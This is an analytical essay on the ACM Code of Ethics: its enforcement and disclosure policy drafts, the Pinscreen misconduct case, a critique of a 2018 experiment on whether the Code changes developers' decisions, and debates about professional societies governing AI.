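Draft 2 would leave current practice mostly unchanged for minor violations, in which the harm is repairable and the respondent generally accepts responsibility. For more serious violations, ACM would tell the complainant and witnesses what sanctions it had imposed, and could inform the respondent's employer. If some members of a community already knew of the harm, ACM would normally tell that community's leaders the respondent's name, the finding and the penalty. It could also warn other organizations, or people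 the respondent might harm next, but it would not have to name anyone publicly.

The committee illustrated the change with an invented case. Frank, a powerful researcher, repeatedly touches a student volunteer named Hannah at conference events and tries to kiss her in a taxi. ACM bans him from its conferences for five years. Under the practice of the time, ACM would tell only Frank and Hannah and record the sanction in the database. Under Draft 2, ACM would also identify him to the leaders of the special interest group and the conference, and to the group's CARES team. In the real collusion case, leaders in computer architecture would have learned the names of the ring's other members under Draft 2.

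The committee's main argument for disclosure was that it prevents harm. People who hear nothing after a scandal make their own assumptions about what ACM did. If they know that ACM acted, they are more willing to report misconduct, and would-be offenders know that they risk a penalty. But the committee acknowledged that ACM wants most offenders to learn their lesson and return to the community. In some cases, word of confidential sanctions had already spread, and colleagues had shunned people beyond the official penalty.

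A law firm that reviewed Draft 2 for ACM warned that "the risk of a defamation claim is significant". It advised that even a description without a name could expose ACM to a lawsuit if people who knew the circumstances could identify the respondent. It added that ACM had no duty to name known harassers and could already disclose information in cases of serious harm. The quoted warning is about the risk of being sued, not of losing, but a volunteer-run society has reason to fear the cost of either.

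The warning applies much less to another part of Draft 2, which would have ACM publish yearly totals of complaints, dismissals, investigations and findings. Totals do not identify anyone unless ACM breaks them down very finely, and the Publications Board already releases such totals. ACM could give members the same figures for the Code without the risks that worried its lawyers.

Members raised narrower objections in the consultation. One wanted to delete a clause that let decision-makers depart from the policy in particular cases, arguing that it undercut the policy's limits and increased the risk of defamation claims. If the clause stayed, the member wanted people with legal responsibility for ACM to have to approve each departure. Another doubted that every witness should automatically learn the outcome, since some testify about a single piece of evidence and know nothing of the underlying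 complaint. In ACM's thread *Section 2.3 Complaints under investigation*, a member asked ACM to define "publicly", because the draft banned public disclosure of open cases but allowed awards committees to know about them.

The committee also described Draft 2 as a break with the practice of other professional societies. Yet IEEE, ACM's partner in the ISCA investigation, has named someone it sanctioned. IEEE's *Notice to Membership* (2023) gave all its members the name of a person it had suspended for five years and the states where he had worked. The notice shows that a comparable society was willing to accept the risk in at least one case, but IEEE's board specifically decided to publish it, so IEEE may not name everyone it sanctions.

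ACM planned to take any unresolved issues to its Council in June 2023. Wolf lists the consultation as ending in March 2024 but doesn't give its result, and no adopted version of the policy appears to be public. ACM may have put parts of the draft into the new enforcement policy it completed that month. But ACM has not published yearly totals for Code complaints, which suggests that it has not put at least that part of Draft 2 into practice.

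### Academic misconduct and harmful products

The cases ACM has disclosed are about peer review, plagiarism, citations and the treatment of students, while most of the ethics committee's case studies are about products, such as a corrupted content filter, automated weapons and deceptive buttons. The case study closest to the disclosed cases is the invented one about an abusive team leader.

One case did involve a commercial product, but ACM judged it under its publishing rules. In 2017 Pinscreen, a startup led by the computer scientist Hao Li, demonstrated software at SIGGRAPH, ACM's computer graphics conference. The software appeared to turn a photograph into an animated 3D head within seconds. According to Retraction Watch's *Deepfake pioneer to lose two papers after misconduct finding* (2023), the Publications Board's ethics and plagiarism committee found that the presenters had shown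 pre-generated images as if the software were creating them live. In September 2022 the committee decided that the falsification extended to a journal article. It ordered the retraction of two papers and banned the authors for five years from publishing with ACM or holding official roles in its publications. Li denied any fabrication and said that the rules allowed preloaded images in case the connection failed.

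The decision became public only because Iman Sadeghi, a former Pinscreen executive, posted ACM's letter on his website. ACM's director of publications told Retraction Watch that the letter was confidential. Sadeghi had presented the demonstration, but he had also reported it to ACM. He asked ACM to reconsider his penalty, arguing that Hao Li had coerced him and then fired him for objecting, and that punishing them both equally went against "the spirit of the Code".

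The Publications Board could act because the demonstration took place at an ACM conference and the papers appeared in ACM publications. If Pinscreen had misled only customers or investors, any complaint to ACM would have had to be made under the Code. Under ACM's published penalties, a five-year ban is also severe enough that the board forwards the evidence to the ethics committee. Retraction Watch did not report any subsequent Code case.

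ACM may have sanctioned members for harmful products without anyone outside ACM learning of it. The Tao Li case is one of perhaps 9 to 24 Code investigations in the period with available figures, and ACM publicized it because the Council made an exception. The other investigations could include engineers who shipped dangerous software, or they could all be disputes between academics.

Still, most cases are probably academic. Researchers depend on ACM's journals and conferences, so they have more reason to bring complaints to it. A publishing ban can seriously damage their careers, but it would have little effect on a software engineer who never publishes. Research misconduct also tends to leave evidence in ACM's own systems, such as reviews and submitted drafts, whereas ACM has little access to a company's internal decisions.

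## Whether the Code changes what developers and companies do

ACM can do little to penalize an engineer who never publishes with it, so the Code can affect most products only if the people who build them read it and choose to follow it. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) compared the choices of people who had just seen the Code with those of people who had not, and found no significant difference.

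### The 2018 experiment

The three researchers, from North Carolina State University, modeled their experiment on a 1998 study in which Cleek and Leonard tested a corporate code on business students. They first interviewed software researchers about ethical decisions from their own work, but the interviewees could not always recall any or seemed uncomfortable discussing them. The team instead took 82 posts about ethical problems from Software Engineering Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site, and sorted them into six groups, such as user data collection and honesty to customers.

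The team wrote 15 vignettes based on these posts, each a short invented situation with two possible actions, and adapted six more from Cleek and Leonard. Nine graduate students tried out all 21. The team favored vignettes on which the students disagreed, reasoning that people don't need a code to answer easy questions. The final 11 consisted of seven from Stack Exchange and four from Cleek and Leonard. The team kept two of the 11 because they resembled recent scandals, whether or not the students disagreed on them.

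The participants were 63 undergraduates, who received extra credit in a software engineering course, and 105 American developers with at least five years' experience, whom a survey company recruited for $4,000. Each imagined having just joined a company as a lead developer. Twenty-nine students and 49 professionals, chosen at random, were told that the ACM Code was the backbone of the company's culture, and were shown a short version with a link to the full text. The control group, 34 students and 56 professionals, were told only that the backbone was strong ethical standards. Everyone then went through the vignettes in random order, choosing one of the two actions or "unsure" for each.

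The researchers compared the groups with the Kruskal-Wallis test, which ranks everyone's answers to a vignette together and compares the two groups' average ranks. It gives a p-value, the probability that chance would produce a gap at least that large if the Code made no difference. The usual cutoff for statistical significance is 5%.

If the tests for the 11 vignettes were independent and the Code did nothing, there would still be a 43% chance of at least one false alarm at the 5% significance level. The researchers therefore applied the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the results that count as significant. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with a cutoff of 5% divided by 11, or about 0.45%. The cutoff for the next smallest is twice that, and so on up to 5% for the largest. If any p-value falls below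 its cutoff, that result and all those with smaller p-values count as significant.

Neither students nor professionals showed a significant difference on any vignette. The table gives the counts for the two vignettes based on scandals and for one on intellectual property, where the professionals' answers differed most.

| Vignette | Participants | Saw the Code: A / unsure / B | Control: A / unsure / B |
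|---|---|---|---|
| Dieselgate | Students | 5 / 1 / 23 | 7 / 3 / 24 |
| Dieselgate | Professionals | 21 / 1 / 27 | 21 / 3 / 32 |
| Waymo | Students | 0 / 2 / 27 | 1 / 1 / 32 |
| Waymo | Professionals | 5 / 3 / 41 | 6 / 3 / 47 |
| Intellectual property | Students | 13 / 6 / 10 | 16 / 10 / 8 |
| Intellectual property | Professionals | 35 / 5 / 9 | 28 / 8 / 20 |

The Waymo vignette resembles the case of an engineer who took self-driving car code home and then left for a competitor. Option A is to copy data to a personal drive and continue at home, and option B is to stay late at work. Dieselgate was the scandal over Volkswagen diesel cars whose software cut pollution only when it detected an official test. The article doesn't print the options for the Dieselgate vignette, but A must be to build the cheating software, because if B were, only 16 students in the whole study would have declined.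 None of the 19 students who recognized the scandal chose to build it.

None of the 19 students who mentioned the Volkswagen scandal would cheat, while 12 of the other 44 would (p = .013). McNamara and colleagues suggested that stories of scandals might influence developers where a code does not. Anandayuvaraj's short review of the experiment, *Does ACM's code of ethics change ethical decision making in software development?* (2022), took up the idea of using such stories as lessons. But the researchers did not randomly assign students to learn about the scandal, and those who follow such news may already care more about ethics. The researchers also asked about news stories only after the vignettes, so a student who had just chosen to cheat had a reason not to mention Volkswagen. And students who recognized the scandal may have avoided cheating because they knew it had cost Volkswagen billions,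 without having learned to judge other dilemmas better. A proper test would show the story to a random half of the participants and then give all of them dilemmas that differ from it.

### From "no observed effect" to "no effect"

NC State announced the result under a stronger headline, *Code of Ethics Doesn't Influence Decisions of Software Developers*. Later writers have used the result similarly. *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence* (2022) cites it to support the claim that guidelines alone do not affect professionals' decisions, which the experiment was too small to establish.

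The following calculation shows the smallest effect the study could reliably have detected among the professionals. It assumes that about half of the control group chooses option A, and it uses the usual 5% significance cutoff without correcting for multiple tests.

- Standard error of the gap between the groups: √(0.5 × 0.5 × (1/49 + 1/56)) ≈ 9.8 percentage points.
- Multiplier for an 80% chance of detecting a real effect: 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80.
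- Smallest gap detectable with that probability: 2.80 × 9.8 ≈ 27 percentage points.

The figure for students is about 35 points. For professionals, it rises to about 36 points under the strictest cutoff of the correction. If the Code persuaded one developer in ten to refuse to build something harmful, that would be a substantial benefit from a free document, but the experiment would have had only about a one-in-six chance of detecting it on any given vignette, even without the correction. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 390 people in each group.

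In the intellectual property vignette, 71% of the professionals who saw the Code chose option A, against 50% of the control group. Recalculating the test from the published counts gives a p-value of about .02, which would be significant if this were the only vignette but is not after the correction for multiple comparisons. The students leaned slightly the other way, so the gap may well be chance. The article also does not print the options, so readers can't tell from the counts whether A was the more ethical choice. But the result is hardly evidence that the Code has no effect, because the difference was 21 points and the study could reliably detect only differences of 27 points or more.

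The control group also made an effect harder to detect. Both groups heard that their new company cared about ethics, so the experiment measured what the Code adds to that general statement. If any reminder about ethics makes people more careful, both groups would have improved and the comparison would not have shown it. The Waymo vignette also left little room for improvement, since at least 84% of every group chose to stay late.

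The study also doesn't establish how closely participants read the Code. The researchers tracked the students' use of the website, and the result held when they left out two students who had neither opened the full Code nor spent 30 seconds on the background page. But 30 seconds is too short to absorb 25 principles, and the researchers did not track the professionals, for privacy reasons. Even careful readers had seen the Code once, alone, before answering questions about an imaginary job. The experiment measured what people said they would do and could not measure the effect of years of teaching or of colleagues who bring up the Code in meetings.

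Of the 49 professionals who had just seen the Code, 21 said they would build the software to cheat the emissions test, which should still worry ACM regardless of how the two groups compare. Building it conflicts with the Code's principles on harm, honesty and respect for rules, so vagueness in the Code doesn't explain their answers. Across both groups, 42 of the 105 professionals chose to build it, yet 100 said that ethical behavior was definitely or probably important for success in an organization, so at least 37 gave both answers. Some may have clicked through a paid survey without much thought, although the researchers excluded the fastest respondents. *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (2026), on computer science students' job searches, discusses another explanation, "ethical fading", in which people make unethical choices while believing that they are keeping to their principles.

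### Other studies of codes and decisions

McNamara and colleagues list six earlier studies, mostly from business, in which people made fewer unethical decisions when a code was present, and two that found no significant effect, including the Cleek and Leonard study they were following. The count favors codes, but it doesn't account for the quality of each study, and studies that find an effect are generally easier to publish.

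The evidence closest to computing is less encouraging. In 1996 Harrington found that codes had little effect on whether information systems employees would misuse computers, for instance by writing viruses or breaking into systems. Their tendency to deny responsibility mattered more. But the study covered only misuse, and most of the Code's hard questions are about what to build.

No replication of the 2018 experiment appears to have been published. Recent research has looked more at how people reason and at the pressures they work under. *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* cites work by Hedayati-Mehdiabadi (2022) on students in a computing ethics course at a small university in the American Midwest. When explaining their decisions, few of the students referred to the ethical theories they had been taught. The finding is about ethical theories rather than the Code, but the Code also depends on people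 using the principles they know.

Developers also report that business pressure interferes with ethical considerations. *Who Speaks for Ethics?* (2025), a survey of software developers, found that 14 of the 22 respondents who put deadlines first reported such interference, as did 14 of the 25 who put investors' expectations first. Both groups reported significantly more interference than respondents whose priority was quality. These are small groups describing their own work, and the survey did not test any code of ethics. If they are right, a developer can know the Code well and still lack the time to act on it. Participants in the 2018 experiment had no deadline, so the Code may have even less effect at work than it did there.

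### Vardi's criticism

A developer's employer usually sets the deadlines and decides what to build. *Ethics in the Software Development Process* (2020) argues that whether a tool should exist at all is often a question for business ethics, not for the development team. The Code gives duties to leaders, but ACM has no authority over a company, only over those of its leaders who are ACM members.

Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist and senior editor of Communications of the ACM, thinks ACM has avoided the problem of unethical corporate behavior. His 2022 column, *ACM, Ethics, and Corporate Behavior*, looks at surveillance capitalism, in which companies collect personal data to sell targeted advertising. He accepts that this business model is legal but considers it unethical, because he finds it very hard to argue that it supports the public good, as the Code's preamble requires. Yet Google, which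 sells targeted advertising, funds the $1 million prize for the Turing Award, ACM's highest honor.

Vardi knew of only one part of ACM that had seriously discussed its relationship with such companies. In December 2020 Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's team on ethical AI, left the company in a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. Google then fired another leading researcher on the team, Margaret Mitchell. ACM's conference on fairness, accountability and transparency suspended Google's sponsorship in response. The decision shows that a group within ACM can act against a company without waiting for a complaint about a member. Vardi does not report that the suspension changed anything at Google, which could easily do without sponsoring one conference.

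People who nominate or endorse a candidate for an ACM award must state that, to the best of their knowledge, the candidate has done nothing that violates the Code. Vardi asks how this applies to the officers and technical leaders of technology companies. If running a surveillance business violates the Code, ACM would have to deny awards to some of the most prominent people in computing. Otherwise, the rule that the public good comes first has little force over the business that earns the largest companies most of their money.

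ACM could reply that "surveillance capitalism" is too broad to be a violation in itself. Targeted advertising pays for services that billions of people use for free, and the harm depends on what a company collects and what it does with it. In its case studies, the ethics committee judges specific features, such as a filter or a button. A complaint against an executive would likewise need to identify a decision the executive made. This is a fair objection to condemning a whole industry under the Code, but it doesn't explain why ACM has said so little about particular practices of its largest sponsors.

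Vardi has since extended his criticism to employees. In 2019 he wrote that the remedy for an offensive business model was law, "rather than an ethics outrage". In *I Was Wrong about the Ethics Crisis* (2024), he still wants laws but now thinks that computing has an ethics crisis as well. He uses the Code's preamble to ask whether it is ethical to work for Big Tech, and answers that it depends. His example is Uber under its founder Travis Kalanick, where he writes that many employees stayed even though they knew the company skirted regulations and dismissed safety issues.

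Vardi believes that most Big Tech workers don't ask themselves hard questions, but he cites no survey. His earlier column includes a counterexample, since many Google employees publicly protested the treatment of Gebru's paper. Neither column shows whether the Code influenced those who protested or those who kept quiet.

### Professional societies as enforcers

Some scholars of AI governance hope that organizations outside government can set limits that companies will respect. Gutierrez, Marchant and Michael (2021), introducing a special issue of a technology journal, define such "soft law" as expectations that are "not directly enforced by government". *Professional Societies as Adopters and Enforcers of AI Soft Law*, a paper from the same year, cites the *Communications of the ACM* notice of Tao Li's expulsion. That case shows that a society can punish a professor for corrupting peer review,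 but not that it can stop a company from releasing a product.

According to Gutierrez and colleagues' summary of an article by Sara Jordan, a review board for AI needs the power to compel action if it is to have an impact, and it must settle which professionals it covers and how far into the future it assesses risks. ACM has a problem with the first two requirements. It can compel only people who want to remain members or take part in its activities, and a programmer can build AI systems for a living without doing either. An engineer expelled from ACM can keep working, whereas an American lawyer who loses their license has to stop practicing.

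The University of Oxford's *Authority of codes of ethics* says the AI field is so diverse that many people working in it may have no corresponding professional body. It adds that general, aspirational codes may have little effect on people who ignore them.

Other professions have set limits without requiring a license. In Stanford HAI's *AI Developers Need a Code of Responsible Conduct*, the political scientist Rob Reich gives the example of the gene-editing tool CRISPR. One of its inventors, Jennifer Doudna, helped bring together biomedical researchers and their societies, which adopted a moratorium on editing human eggs, sperm and embryos. The moratorium named a specific act, so everyone could tell when a researcher broke it a few years later. The Code's broad principles include no comparable ban on building a particular kind of system, so it is poorly suited to setting such limits.

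If ACM wanted to prohibit specific conduct, American competition law might allow it. *Antitrust compliant AI industry self regulation* (2021) suggests that a professional body's ban on members building unsafe AI could plausibly qualify for the "rule of reason", under which a court weighs a restriction's benefits to competition against its harms. The ban would have to correct a market failure, such as clients' inability to judge what professionals sell them, and must not directly affect prices or output. The paper does not predict that such a ban would clearly win in court, and the output condition looks hard to meet because the ban is meant to reduce the number of unsafe systems built.

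### Education, adoption and work with non-members

Defenders of the Code can answer that it was never meant to work mainly by punishment. *The Future of Professional Ethics in Computing*, a 2025 Communications of the ACM column by Bernd Stahl and Susan Winter, credits professional codes with raising awareness, stimulating debate and helping to develop good practice. Stahl and Winter see discussion among professionals and with the rest of society as the key. On this view, an experiment in which people read the Code alone tests the wrong thing. But Stahl and Winter give no evidence that discussion changes what developers build, so their account is a hypothesis about how the Code might work.

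When ACM released the 2018 version of its Code, it was planning teaching modules for every level from primary school to university. The Conversation's *Programmers need ethics when designing the technologies that influence people's lives* quotes a young programmer who had just read the Code and said, "Now I know what to tell my boss". Being able to cite a professional standard puts an employee in a better position than citing only their own discomfort. The remark doesn't show whether the programmer spoke up or the boss listened.

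The Code has also spread to other organizations. Wolf reported in 2024 that IFIP, an international federation of computing societies, had adopted it, and that the ethics committee had begun working with BCS, the British society, on possibly adopting it too. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) has adapted the Code for its members, largely by replacing "computing professional" with "AI professional". This partly addresses the concern that AI has no professional body, although people in the field don't have to join either AAAI or ACM.

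When another society adopts the Code, more people formally accept its principles. In Britain, adoption could also change which principles members accept, since the current BCS code tends to favor the employer over the public. But the adopting society still has to teach the Code and handle complaints, and a list of adopters doesn't show how anyone behaves.

The committee's efforts to reach people outside ACM are at an earlier stage. By mid-2024 it had spent $5,000 exploring whether to apply the Code to non-members and another $5,000 on the Code's role in AI ethics. In June 2024 it started working with UNESCO on using the Code in a framework for AI accountability. If governments or companies adopted that framework, the Code could reach people who have never heard of ACM. Extending the complaints procedure to non-members would achieve less, because ACM could only exclude them from things like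 its conferences, journals and awards.

The project that best fits the evidence on deadlines is a set of tools meant to build attention to ethics into developers' daily work and so change corporate cultures. The committee was also planning workshops, based on its CARE questions, for professionals who lack confidence in ethics. Wolf's report lists these activities but does not measure their effects. ACM could test the tools by giving them to some teams at a company a few months before the others, and comparing how often each group raised a concern and how often a manager changed the product in response.
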